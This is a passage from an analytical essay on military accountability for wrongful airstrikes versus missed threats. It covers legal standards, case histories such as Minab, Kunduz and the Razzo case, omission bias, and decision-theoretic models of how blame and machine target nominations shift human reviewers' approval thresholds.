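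The difference in how likely the two errors are to be discovered matters less for someone who reviews targets than for someone who guards a base. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a target and an attack follows, the attack is almost certain to be discovered, but the wrong rejection may have almost no chance of being discovered.

### Tracing the error to a person

In principle, a wrongful strike should be easier to trace than a missed threat. A designated officer has to approve the strike, the crew and controllers communicate in a text chat that someone can save, the aircraft records video, and a particular plane drops the bomb at a particular minute. A failure to build a protective fence leaves no such record.

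The military has often failed to use this advantage. The coalition against the Islamic State attributes every civilian death to the coalition as a whole and not to any one country, according to the Department of War. This makes diplomatic sense, because smaller allies might leave if each had to answer publicly for its own bombs. But it means that relatives of the dead are not told even which air force was responsible. Units also often assessed the damage from their own strikes. Since December 2023, Pentagon rules have barred units from assessing events in which they were directly involved.

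In base defense, a commander is responsible for the safety of the troops before anything happens, so after an attack investigators already have someone to hold responsible, even if other people made the actual mistakes. The military could apply the same principle to the commander who approved a strike, and it did so at least in part after Kunduz. More often, investigators have traced the error back through an analyst, a database and a partner force until no single person seemed responsible.

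If targeting software records every decision, A would probably rise more for rejections than for approvals, because approvals already leave a crater and a strike log, while a rejection may have left only a closed file.

### Fault and the law

Most of the law that could apply to either error is in the U.S. Uniform Code of Military Justice. Several of its offenses require only negligence, which is less serious than recklessness because a reckless person sees a serious risk and goes ahead anyway.

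| Offense | Error it could fit | Least fault that is enough | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dereliction of duty | Both | Negligence | 18 months in prison if the neglect leads to a death |
| Misbehavior before the enemy | Mainly missed threats | Neglect that endangers a unit, or a willful failure to engage the enemy | Death |
| Negligent homicide | Wrongful strikes | Negligence | 3 years in prison |
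| Involuntary manslaughter | Wrongful strikes | Culpable negligence, which is more serious than ordinary carelessness | 10 years in prison |
| War crime of attacking civilians | Wrongful strikes | Intent, or recklessness on some views | Life in prison or death under US law |

The most relevant offense is dereliction of duty. Prosecutors have to show that a person had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it willfully, through neglect or through culpable inefficiency. They do not have to show that anyone meant harm or that harm occurred. The Army has used the term in a case unrelated to war. Hulkower (2024), in *Three Army Officers Disciplined For 'Dereliction Of Duty' After Gunman Killed 18*, reports that the Army Reserve disciplined three officers in the chain of command of a reservist who carried out a mass shooting in Maine while off duty. The officers had no direct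 part in the killing, but the Army faulted them for failings concerning the gunman's mental health care.

A war crime is harder to prove than a violation of the law of war. Rona (2026) points out in *The Iranian School Strike* that such a violation is not necessarily a war crime. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and a state violates the law if its forces don't, but convicting an individual normally also requires proof of intent. The murder provision of the US War Crimes Act also exempts deaths incidental to a lawful attack.

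Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Hathaway and Khan maintain that it is. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, concludes that the Minab strike may be criminal if it resulted from recklessness. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, questions whether the rulings of international tribunals support that standard, and whether such rulings should count as a source of customary law as much as many lawyers assume.

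The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* goes further than most by arguing that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but that a gross failure can be evidence of intent or recklessness. It concludes that the failure at Minab was so obvious that the targeting staff must at least have accepted the risk. That last inference is hasty. If, as officials later claimed, the staff really believed that the software would flag an outdated record, they were careless about a risk they did not see. That is negligence, possibly severe, but recklessness requires someone to have noticed the danger.

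Negligence is enough for dereliction, though. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), a blog post that summarizes another writer's legal analysis, carelessness does not make the school strike a war crime but may still violate the military code. After the Kunduz hospital attack, John Sifton of Human Rights Watch told reporters that recklessness or negligence does not necessarily clear someone under US military law. Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016) quotes him and likewise describes the killings as either reckless or negligent, but calls the question of criminal liability complicated.

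The phrase "honest mistake" obscures the difference between crimes of intent and offenses of negligence. An honest mistake about the facts is a defense to a crime of intent even if the mistake was foolish, because someone who takes a school for a barracks does not intend to attack a school. For an offense of negligence, the mistake must also be reasonable. Captain Urban's defense of the strikes in Iraq and Syria included the condition that a strike was "taken with the best available information", which comes close to a test of reasonableness. An investigator who finds that everyone was honest still has to determine whether their mistakes were reasonable.

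The rules of engagement favor action in one respect. Under the Joint Chiefs' standing rules of 2005, unit commanders have an "inherent right and obligation" to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, so a captain who fails to shoot at an incoming jet may have breached a duty. The obligation matters less to most people who review nominated targets, since they are usually considering a building or vehicle that poses no immediate threat. They also have an opposing duty, because in July 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to require a presumption that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. Chappell had criticized the manual in 2022 for lacking this presumption.

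The law alone does not explain why missed threats lead to discipline more often. Negligence is enough to punish either error, and the homicide offenses make a wrongful strike the greater legal risk in theory.

The questions investigators ask seem to matter more. The error behind the Kabul drone strike certainly killed ten people, but the military found no criminal negligence, a conclusion that Human Rights Watch said the published facts did not justify. In the Manda Bay review, General Funk applied a much lower threshold and found people negligent in their "actions or inactions", according to The Hill's *Leadership, security failures led to deadly Kenya terror attack*. The Air Force punished eight people for making that attack more likely to succeed.

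The military's usual defense is time pressure, which can justify part of this difference in blame. Someone defending a base has months to notice a gap in the fence, while someone deciding on a strike may have much less time. But time pressure does not excuse analysts who misclassify a building years before anyone bombs it.

The records may also undercount the errors that most resemble fault. Misidentification, or mistaking civilians for fighters, appears in only 4% of the Pentagon's credible cases from Iraq and Syria. It was a major factor in 17% of the incidents at the sites that The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* covers, and in nearly a third of the deaths and injuries there. The Times chose its sites differently, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, an assessor with a few seconds of video can see a body more easily than tell that the dead person was a civilian.

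### Severity

The last factor favors missed threats less clearly than the others do. Both errors typically lead to reprimands, removals and lost promotions. Misbehavior before the enemy carries the death penalty, but a reviewer who rejects a target in good faith is not willfully refusing to fight, and nobody in the earlier cases faced that charge.

Outsiders also can't easily judge how severe the punishments are, because the Pentagon's privacy rules don't let it release administrative punishments of service members. It can announce that it has removed a commander, as Task & Purpose explained after Manda Bay. The public is therefore likely to hear about a captain's dismissal but may never learn of a sergeant's reprimand, whichever error led to it. People inside a unit usually hear about both, so they may understand the penalties better than the public does.

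### Who can complain

Relatives of dead soldiers can raise several of the factors at once. They can ask for documents, name commanders, and press for a second inquiry if the first finds nobody at fault. The families of the six soldiers killed in Kuwait received briefings and a copy of the redacted report. Soldiers from the unit went to the press and called for commanders of the 103rd Sustainment Command to answer for the attack, and someone complained to the Army's inspector general, according to *US Army completes review into deadly Iranian strike in Kuwait* (Turan, 2026). IBTimes UK reported that Major Ramsbottom took his complaint to the Pentagon's inspector general and that his lawyer sent it to leaders in Congress.

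The Army felt it had to answer some of this criticism, even without disciplining anyone. Survivors had alleged that the port lacked medical staff, and investigators counted six medically trained personnel for 165 soldiers. An official told the Associated Press that this was twice what a rifle company of 140 would normally have. The complaint instead emphasizes that there was no physician and only one ambulance.

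The families' power is mostly political. *Feres v. United States*, a 1950 Supreme Court decision, generally prevents service members and their survivors from suing the government over deaths connected with military service. But the Senate confirms senior officers' promotions and Congress funds the armed forces, so a persistent parent with a senator's support can cause serious difficulty for a general.

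Foreign civilians have none of this. Basim Razzo, whose case The New York Times followed, was far better placed than most because he spoke fluent English, had lived in Michigan and had a relative at Yale who wrote about his case in the newspaper. In September 2015 a coalition airstrike on two houses in Mosul killed his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The coalition assessed the case within six weeks, judged it credible and recommended a full investigation, but nobody told him.

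Razzo spent the next year trying to prove to the Americans what they had already concluded. He took a nine-page dossier to the US embassy in Baghdad, which had no office for people like him, so he used the counter for American citizens. A consular officer believed him and passed the case on, but a military lawyer replied that there was no way to prove American involvement. When Razzo wrote again, the recipient's mailbox was full. Reporters who asked about the strike were told the log had no entry for that date. The coalition confirmed the strike after 15 months, and in March 2017 an Army lawyer met Razzo and apologized. He was the first person in Iraq or Syria to be offered a payment during that war. He had calculated his material losses at more than half a million dollars, and he turned down the $15,000 offer.

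Razzo could at least show that his family existed and that someone had bombed them. Relatives of other victims may never meet anyone who wants to record what happened, as Responsible Statecraft (2021) observed of American operations in Yemen. Their own government can also make them hard to reach. Amnesty International could not speak directly to witnesses or the victims' families in Minab because Iran had shut down the internet, according to Amnesty International UK's *USA/Iran*.

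Civilians harmed by US strikes have few legal ways to seek compensation. The Foreign Claims Act lets foreigners claim compensation for harm caused by US forces, but it excludes losses in combat. The military can make voluntary payments without admitting fault, but The Nation (2024) reported that it made none in 2020 and one in 2021. The Department of War decided that payments for the three strikes in Yemen were "not appropriate" and gave no reason. GIJN recounts that a Kabul survivor who had lost his daughter told Khan in 2022 that he was still waiting for his money.

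Legislators take an interest in foreign victims when their own government is exposed to blame. The bombs that fell on Hawija in 2015 were Dutch, although the Americans had planned the strike. The strike became a major scandal in the Netherlands once the public learned that the defense minister had tried to conceal the inquiry's results, according to the article that The Pulitzer Prizes reprinted. It attracted much less attention in the United States.

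### What friendly fire adds

A missed threat is a failure to act and typically kills the military's own people, while a wrongful strike is an act that usually kills foreigners. Friendly fire helps separate these two differences because it is a mistaken attack on one's own side. A military that punished only according to the kind of error would treat friendly fire like a wrongful strike on civilians, while one that considered only who died would treat it like a missed threat.

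| Friendly fire | Killed | Known sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Two Black Hawk helicopters, Iraq, April 1994 | 26, of whom 15 were Americans | Homicide charges dropped, one acquittal, reprimands, five officers barred from flying |
| Tarnak Farm, Afghanistan, April 2002 | 4 Canadian soldiers | Manslaughter charges dropped, one fine, two reprimands |
| British Tornado jet, near Kuwait, March 2003 | 2 British airmen | None |
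| British armored convoy, Iraq, March 2003 | 1 British soldier | None |
| US Navy Hornet jet, Iraq, April 2003 | 1 American pilot | None |
| Pat Tillman, Afghanistan, April 2004 | 1 American soldier and an Afghan ally | Administrative penalties for seven soldiers, later a general's censure |

In 1994 the pilots of two American F-15s patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down. The crew of an American radar plane knew about the helicopters but did not warn the pilots. The Air Force charged one of the pilots with 26 counts of negligent homicide, then dropped the charges. It court-martialed one officer from the radar plane, Captain Jim Wang, for dereliction, but he was acquitted. Relatives and members of Congress protested that nobody had been held responsible. The following year the Air Force's chief of staff, General Ronald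 Fogleman, reviewed the case and barred both pilots and three members of the radar crew from flying duties for at least three years. As after Wanat, outside pressure led to a second review and harsher penalties, but in this case the error was a mistaken attack.

At Tarnak Farm, near Kandahar, Canadian soldiers were training at night with live ammunition. Major Harry Schmidt, an American F-16 pilot, saw the flashes and thought someone was shooting at him. A controller told him to hold fire, but he said he was attacking in self-defense and dropped a 500-pound bomb. The Air Force first charged him with involuntary manslaughter and aggravated assault, but settled on nonjudicial punishment in 2004. A general found him guilty of dereliction, reprimanded him and fined him about $5,700. The duty of self-defense did not excuse him, because the Air Force thought he could have flown away.

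The three cases from 2003 point the other way. US Patriot missile batteries shot down the Tornado and the Hornet. The system had wrongly classified the Tornado as an enemy missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to accept that classification. This is one of the closest historical parallels to a machine nominating the wrong target, and nobody is publicly known to have been punished for it. An American inquiry cleared the pilots who attacked the British convoy. A British coroner later ruled the soldier's death an unlawful killing, but the pilots faced no consequences.

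In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea. The Navy's investigators concluded that the captain had been wrong to fire, but no court-martial is publicly known. The case adds little evidence because both aviators survived, which presumably reduced the pressure to punish someone.

Half of the six fatal cases led to some sanction, a rate between those for famous wrongful strikes and famous missed threats. With so few cases, the three underlying rates could easily be the same. The difference in criminal charges is clearer. Prosecutors charged pilots with homicide after two of the six friendly-fire attacks and after none of the seven famous strikes on civilians. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in five, so this evidence is only suggestive.

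Still, the Tarnak Farm charges counter one argument for leniency, because the Air Force treated a pilot's split-second mistake in a war zone as a possible crime when the dead were Canadian soldiers. The Army also punished concealment in the Tillman case. It first told Tillman's family that he had died under enemy fire, and in 2007 it censured a retired three-star general for misleading investigators. No officer is known to have received a similar punishment for the delayed and sanitized reports about Baghuz.

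The victims' identity is only part of the explanation. The United States punished an attack on Canadians in 2002 but forgave two attacks on the British in 2003, even though Britain was the closer military partner in that war. The attack on the Canadians happened on a quiet night, after the pilot had been explicitly ordered to wait, while the attacks on the British happened during an invasion. The pilot's disregard of the order probably mattered at least as much as his victims' nationality.

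### Harmful acts and harmful omissions

People tend to blame harmful acts more than equally harmful omissions, a tendency researchers call omission bias. Other things being equal, it should make wrongful strikes attract more blame than missed threats. In *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave subjects a story about a tennis player whose opponent has a food allergy. In one version the player recommends the dish that will make his opponent ill. In another he watches the opponent order it and says nothing. He wants to win in both versions, and the result is the same, but many subjects thought the recommendation was worse.

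Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) combined 21 samples from such studies in a meta-analysis. The average effect was moderate, at 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for people's own decisions. They found some signs of publication bias, meaning studies without an effect may have gone unpublished, but the effect remained after most of their corrections for it. Kahn and colleagues apply this research to military software and suggest it helps explain why people worry more about officers who follow a bad recommendation than about officers who ignore a good one.

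The Stark captain lost his career and the Vincennes captain kept his, which is the opposite of what we would expect if omission bias governed military discipline. The bias still counts against the claim that reviewers have more to fear from rejecting a target than from approving one, because a reviewer who rejects a target can tell investigators, and perhaps believe, that the enemy did the killing.

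Two features of military life probably weaken the bias. The first is duty. Most of the experiments involve people with no particular duty to each other, whereas a commander has a duty to protect the troops. Haidt and Baron (1996) found that people distinguish less between acts and omissions when the person responsible has a role that carries obligations to the victim. Yeung and colleagues also found some indication that responsibility changes the effect, but they had too few studies to be sure.

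Second, a large organization can break an act into omissions. The person who fires the missile has a valid order and a target that others have checked. Others failed to act, such as the analyst who did not update the database, the planner who did not call in a civilian-harm specialist and the officer who did not ask for more footage. After a strike like the one on the Minab school, investigators may find a long list of omissions and no one who seems to have committed the act.

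## How unequal blame shifts the decision to approve a target

Researchers can calculate how expected blame should change a reviewer's approvals before testing whether it does. The calculation needs only the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the target is a threat and the weight the reviewer gives to each error. Unequal blame can greatly reduce the evidence a reviewer demands, but only under conditions that many military targets do not meet.

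### The approval threshold

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability *p* that a building holds enemy rockets. If the reviewer approves the target, there is a chance of 1 − *p* that the strike is wrongful, at a cost of *W*. If the reviewer rejects it, there is a chance of *p* that a real threat survives, at a cost of *M*. Some surviving threats never do any harm, so *M* is an average over those that do and those that don't. The expected costs are:

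- approving: *(1 − p) × W*
- rejecting: *p × M*

Approving is the cheaper choice when

*p > W / (W + M)*

The fraction on the right is the approval threshold, which depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. A reviewer who thinks a wrongful strike is four times as bad as a missed threat should approve a target only if the probability that it is a real threat is above 0.80. If the reviewer thinks the two errors are equally bad, the threshold falls to 0.50.

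Doctors face the same problem with patients who may not be ill. *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions* credits Pauker and Kassirer with the "treatment threshold", the probability of illness above which a doctor should treat. If a treatment helps the sick nine times as much as it harms the healthy, the doctor should treat whenever the probability is above 10%.

There is some evidence that doctors behave roughly this way. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 participants, nearly all practicing physicians, descriptions of patients who might have a blood clot in the lung or a relapse of leukemia, and told them what probability of illness would justify treatment. Fewer participants chose to treat as this threshold rose. But a model that combined the threshold with the regret each participant expected to feel fitted their choices better than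 the threshold alone.

This survey suggests that people may apply their own threshold even after learning the official one. But regret is not the same as a reprimand, and the survey was small and asked about imaginary patients.

### Whose costs count

The law of war does not set values for *W* and *M*. The Pentagon's presumption of civilian status makes rejection the default but does not specify the probability needed to overcome it. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* quotes the manual as calling the presumption the "starting point" for a commander's good-faith judgment. According to Lawfare, nobody claims that commanders must hold fire whenever they have any doubt, but some doubts are too serious for a commander to strike in good faith.

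The legal paper *Killing in the Fog of War* (Haque, 2012) describes a "Balancing Approach" that leading states and practitioners favor, in which the required certainty varies with the military and humanitarian stakes. The threshold formula works the same way, since a larger *M* lowers the threshold.

According to *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), Haque would require attackers to have both a reasonable belief that the target is a combatant and a sufficiently large gain. The article proposes replacing reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, which usually means more likely than not. In the formula, this is a threshold of 0.50, which someone would choose if they considered the two errors equally bad. Many people would find that low for a strike on a family's house.

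Whatever costs the law or the military would assign, the reviewer also has personal ones. Let *w* be the expected blame for a wrongful strike and *m* the expected blame for a missed threat, each of them the product of the chances of discovery, tracing and a finding of fault and the severity of the sanction. The reviewer's threshold is then

*(W + w) / (W + w + M + m)*

Even severe sanctions do not change the threshold if the ratio of *w* to *m* equals the ratio of *W* to *M*. The threshold falls only if blame is weighted more heavily toward missed threats than the reviewer's other reasons are.

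Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which someone acts on behalf of others but has different incentives. Cofone and Strandburg argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) that the people who design or buy decision-making software may work too hard to eliminate the errors that others will notice or blame on them, and not hard enough on the rest. Similarly, they argue that public officials may worry more about releasing a defendant who then commits a crime than about detaining people unnecessarily.

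The comparison with bail is useful, but it makes the argument about reviewers look stronger than it is, because a court can trace a defendant's crime to the judge who released them far more easily than a military can trace a rocket to a rejected target.

### What a machine's recommendation adds

So far, the reviewer's penalties for errors have not depended on how the target came up for review. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, drop that assumption. Their main example is a judge who has to jail or release a defendant before trial and gets advice from an algorithm. The algorithm draws on a large database of past defendants, and the judge has heard this defendant answer questions in court, so each has information the other lacks.

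The judge and the designer of the algorithm agree on how bad it is to jail a harmless person or release a dangerous one. But the judge suffers an extra loss after making an error against the recommendation, for example by releasing someone the algorithm had marked for jail who then commits a crime. This loss can represent blame that depends on the recommendation, although the model also allows for losses unrelated to blame.

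In targeting, a strike corresponds to jail and a rejection to release. (McLaughlin and Spiess call jail the "safe" decision, which is not a word for a strike.) Let *Δ* be the added penalty for rejecting a nominated target that proves to be real. The approval threshold for nominated targets falls to

*W / (W + M + Δ)*

The model has penalties for deviating from advice but no discount for following it. A discount would be a natural addition, though. McLaughlin and Spiess themselves point out that a manager can more easily explain a disappointing hire if every test had favored the candidate. A reviewer who approved a target that turned out to be a clinic could similarly say that the system had nominated it. If that reduces the cost by *δ*, the threshold is

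*(W − δ) / (W − δ + M + Δ)*

A nomination therefore makes approval more likely in two ways. It is evidence, so it should raise *p* if the system is any good. It also lowers the threshold that *p* has to pass, which is the distortion.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger penalty never makes people follow the recommendation less, and that it never improves decisions if the person and the designer agree about the basic costs. The advice can do more harm than no advice when the penalty is very high and the person has much better information than the machine, because the person then follows poor advice instead of using that information.

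The penalty matters most for doubtful targets. A reviewer who knows that a building is a school does not risk missing a threat by rejecting it, so even a very large *Δ* does not change the decision. In the Minab case, the accounts so far do not suggest that anyone who approved the strike knew the building was a school. The model does little to explain a mistake like that one.

Two of their extensions matter for targeting. In one, the human and the designer disagree about the basic costs from the start, so the penalty can improve decisions by correcting a bias in the other direction. A lower threshold is therefore not automatically worse. For example, a reviewer who demanded 99% certainty before striking a missile launcher aimed at a city would arguably need some correction.

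In the other extension, any deviation from the advice has a cost, whether or not it proves to be an error. Call it *d*. A reviewer who turns down a nomination may have to write a justification, or explain to an impatient commander why the list is short. The threshold is then

*(W − d) / (W + M)*

but never less than zero. This cost does not depend on a later attack. In an extreme case, where *d* is larger than *W*, the reviewer would approve a target while knowing it was civilian. McLaughlin and Spiess consider that prediction less realistic for most of the situations they have in mind, and it would describe a criminal more than a nervous analyst. Smaller values of *d* are easy to imagine.

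Recommendation-dependent costs can also arise without an institution imposing them. McLaughlin and Spiess derive the same pattern from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains. If people treat the recommended action as their reference point and give losses double weight, the cost of wrongly rejecting a nominated target doubles. An approval threshold of 0.80 would then fall to 0.67.

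### What the reviewer contributes

A reviewer's threshold is the amount of evidence they require, so it doesn't measure how much difference they make. Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a measure of that difference in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They apply it to a weapon system that scans an area and classifies each object it finds as a target or not. An operator then decides whether to attack.

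Their measure comes from information theory, which expresses uncertainty as a quantity called entropy. They take the uncertainty about whether an attack will happen and ask how much of it is left once one knows the machine's classification:

*human share = uncertainty left after the machine's classification / total uncertainty*

The human's share is zero if the machine's classification fully determines the decision, and 100% if the operator ignores the machine completely. In an invented case, the machine marks half of all objects as targets. An operator who follows it 90% of the time, whichever way it classifies an object, has a share of 47%. If the operator follows it 99% of the time, the share drops to 8%.

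The share measures the operator's influence, not the quality of their decisions, so an operator who approved targets by tossing a coin would get 100%. It also measures causal contribution, which may have little to do with how much the operator is blamed afterward. Douer and Meyer warn that people who contributed very little could still be held legally liable.

To predict the share, they assume a rational operator who knows how accurate the machine is. The operator's behavior depends on how common targets are, how well the human and the machine can each distinguish targets from other objects, and a ratio of payoffs equivalent to *W/M*. In their main numerical example that ratio is 2/3, so overlooking a target is worse than attacking the wrong object, and the approval threshold is only 0.40. Their wrong objects do not have to be civilians, and attacking one may only waste ammunition, but the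 example shows how much the decision to approve depends on a ratio that somebody has to choose.

The human share falls quickly as the machine improves. When the machine is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets apart, the share is below 20%, and when it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. When the two are equally good, the share is 40% to 60% if both are accurate and 60% to 80% if neither is accurate, because an inaccurate machine adds little to what the operator can already see.

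These figures are for an operator and designers who agree on how bad each error is. If they disagree strongly, the operator relies less on the machine. When the machine is three times as good as the human, the share rises from less than 10% to between 40% and 50% once the two decision criteria differ by a factor of more than ten.

A reviewer who cares much more about civilians than the machine's designers did has a reason to overrule it, and so affects which targets are approved. Heavier blame for missed threats than for wrongful strikes could bring the reviewer's incentives back into line with the machine's settings. The reviewer would then have less influence on the decision, despite still having full authority to reject a target.

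The ResQu model assumes that the operator's costs do not depend on the machine's classification, so it leaves out the mechanism that McLaughlin and Spiess study. It also assumes that the human and the machine observe unrelated features of the object, such as its shape and its radio signals. That assumption fails when reviewers check a nomination against the same outdated database that produced it, and they may then contribute much less than the model predicts.

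*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which the model's predictions correlated strongly with participants' behavior. However, participants who were bad at the task relied too little on a machine that was better at it.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented to show how the parts fit together. They are not estimates for any real military.

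A reviewer rates how bad each outcome would be on a scale where 100 is the most severe sanction the reviewer fears. Based on conscience alone, the reviewer rates a wrongful strike at 20 and a missed threat at 5. The reviewer would then approve a target only if the probability that it is a real threat is at least 20/25, or 0.80.

We can now add the reviewer's expected blame, counting a finding of fault as 100 units. A wrongful strike has a 0.2 chance of being discovered and traced to the reviewer, and then a 0.05 chance of leading to a finding of fault, so expected blame is 0.2 × 0.05 × 100 = 1. A missed threat has a 0.9 chance of being discovered, then a 0.1 chance of being traced to the reviewer, and then a 0.3 chance of leading to a finding of fault, so expected blame is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 100 = 2.7.

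Finally, suppose a machine nominated the target and the system logs who turned it down. The chance of tracing a missed threat to the reviewer rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and expected blame rises to 13.5. After a wrongful strike, the reviewer can also point to the machine's nomination, which halves the blame for the strike to 0.5.

| Situation | Cost of a wrongful strike | Cost of a missed threat | Approval threshold |
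|---|---|---|---|
| Conscience alone | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |
| With expected blame | 21 | 7.7 | 0.73 |
| With a logged machine nomination | 20.5 | 18.5 | 0.53 |

Unequal blame has a fairly small effect until the log makes rejections traceable. The reviewer then approves targets that are only slightly more likely than not to be threats.

Imagine 1,000 targets for which the reviewer's estimates of the probability of a real threat are accurate and spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a threshold of 0.80, the reviewer approves 200 strikes, of which 20 are wrongful. At 0.73 there are 36 wrongful strikes, and at 0.53 there are about 113. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.53 also reduces the number of real threats that the reviewer rejects from 320 to 138. But by the reviewer's own moral weights of 20 for each wrongful strike and 5 for each rejected threat, the total harm rises from 2,000 to about 2,940.

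The effect looks large because the probabilities are evenly spread. If nearly all nominations had a probability above 0.90, the reviewer would approve them at any of the three thresholds, and blame would change almost no decisions.

The nomination is also evidence, which makes the effect of blame harder to spot. Suppose the reviewer would have put the probability of a real threat at 0.40 without the nomination, and the system is three times as likely to flag a real threat as a harmless object. The nomination should raise the estimate to 0.67, which is enough to approve the target at a threshold of 0.53 but not at 0.73 or 0.80. If an investigator later asked why the strike went ahead, the reviewer would probably cite the evidence, and would be sincere.

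Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter:

| Change to the case with a logged nomination | Approval threshold |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.53 |
| Nobody can trace a missed threat to the reviewer | 0.80 |
| Chance of tracing a missed threat is 0.9 | 0.41 |
| Investigators find fault half as often after a missed threat | 0.64 |
| Investigators find fault ten times as often after a wrongful strike | 0.57 |
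| No discount for following the machine | 0.53 |

Tracing a missed threat to the reviewer matters most because a log could plausibly raise its probability from almost zero to a half or more. In the formula itself, halving discovery, tracing or fault has the same effect.

Following the machine's recommendation reduces the reviewer's blame for a wrongful strike, but this has little effect because the expected blame was already tiny. Even a tenfold rise in the chance of a finding of fault after a wrongful strike raises the threshold for approving a target by only about five percentage points, because the reviewer still expects most wrongful strikes to go undiscovered or untraced.

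### When the effect is weak

The example assumes that someone connects an attack with a particular rejection, which will seldom happen in a planned campaign against fixed sites. If a reviewer spares one warehouse out of several hundred and a rocket lands on a base a month later, the rocket could have come from any of the other warehouses or from a site nobody had found. If the chance of tracing an attack to a rejection is 1 in 100, the threshold in the example returns to 0.80, with or without a log.

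A reviewer in that situation might still approve too many targets for other reasons. A rejection carries an immediate burden, *d*, even if no attack follows. With *W* at 20 and both *M* and *d* at 5, the threshold is 0.60. A commander who wants a long target list can apply this kind of pressure without ever punishing anyone for a missed threat.

The effort of checking a target is another reason to accept a system's recommendation. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models people who receive advice from an AI system and shows that the effort of solving a problem themselves can make it rational to accept the system's answer, even if they would be more accurate alone. If the effort of checking a target is equivalent to a tenth of the difference in value to the reviewer between being right and being wrong, the reviewer should accept the answer of a system that is up to ten percentage points less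 accurate than the reviewer.

At several hundred targets a day, this may explain more approvals than blame does, and it has a different implication for punishment. Blaming people equally for missed threats and wrongful strikes would raise the stakes of being wrong and give them more reason to check. Blaming them more for errors made against the machine's recommendation would give them another reason to agree with it.

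Blame also has little effect on the threshold when both *w* and *m* are close to zero. Conscience, training and orders then set the threshold. The public record since Abbey Gate seems largely to fit this case, although reviewers may fear sanctions that do not appear in it.

Conscience can outweigh blame. In the example, a wrongful strike on the reviewer's conscience has only a fifth of the weight of the most severe sanction, but many people would find killing a family far worse than losing a job. If both conscience weights are ten times as large, at 200 and 50, the threshold with a logged nomination rises from 0.53 to 0.76.

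Law can have a similar effect when someone enforces it. If a lawyer blocks every target below a probability of 0.75, the reviewer's private threshold of 0.53 no longer affects which targets are approved. But the lawyer is also a reviewer and may fear the same blame. Since the law sets no numerical threshold, a lawyer under pressure can lower theirs somewhat.

The last condition is perhaps the most important. The formula includes only approval and rejection, but a reviewer can often hold a target and ask for more evidence. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* similarly extends medicine's treatment threshold to doctors who can order another test first.

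Suppose that holding a target counts as a loss of 1 on the example's scale and that the new evidence settles the question. A reviewer guided only by conscience should reject targets below a probability of 0.20, approve those above 0.95 and hold the rest. If the nomination is logged, the lower limit drops to about 0.05 and the upper limit stays at 0.95. The fear of missing a threat then leads to more requests for drone footage and fewer closed files, but no additional strikes.

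This result assumes that the penalty for a hold is small. It may not be, because drones and analysts are scarce and further footage often doesn't resolve the uncertainty. In the case with a logged nomination, once the penalty exceeds about 10, a hold is never the best choice and the approval threshold is 0.53 again.

### A building and a vehicle

How these conditions combine depends on the target. If planners listed a building weeks ago and nobody expects an attack from it today, a reviewer can delay the decision with little risk while someone checks recent satellite images. If the reviewer rejects the target, probably nobody will ever connect that decision with a soldier's death. Blame for a missed threat should therefore have almost no influence here. If reviewers still approve such targets with little scrutiny, better explanations are haste, trust in the software or a commander's demand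 for more targets.

Suppose a system flags a truck driving toward a crowded gate as a possible bomb. If the reviewer rejects it as a target and it explodes ten minutes later, everyone will know which truck it was and who was watching. The chance that the explosion is traced to the reviewer's decision might be 0.9. Holding the decision for more evidence may be no better than rejecting the target, since the truck could reach the gate first.

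But a reviewer with no fear of blame would also strike the truck on weaker evidence, because the people at the gate may die and conscience adds to the weight of a missed threat. If that weight rises from 5 to 20, the threshold for striking falls from 0.80 to 0.50 before any blame is counted. Adding the blame for a logged rejection, with a 0.9 probability of tracing, lowers the threshold to 0.32.

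Blame can lower the threshold for approving a target furthest when the target is a vehicle, and its effect is also hardest to distinguish there from a sincere wish to protect people. A vehicle does not always require a decision within minutes; the strike cell in Kabul had eight hours to look at a white Corolla.

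## Experiments and field studies on blame and following algorithms

In the worked example, a logged machine nomination lowers a reviewer's approval threshold from 0.73 to 0.53. That result assumes that people get more blame for an error if they went against a recommendation, and that expecting this blame makes them follow recommendations more often. Researchers have tested versions of both assumptions, mostly in courts, hospitals and offices.

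### Blame for overruling an algorithm

In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy asked Americans to rate on a ten-point scale how much they blamed a judge in a hypothetical case. The judge gives probation to a man with repeated drunk-driving offenses, who later causes another drunk-driving accident that kills a pedestrian. In one version the judge decides alone. In the others an algorithm, a probation officer or both give advice first, and the judge either follows a recommendation of probation or rejects a recommendation of prison.

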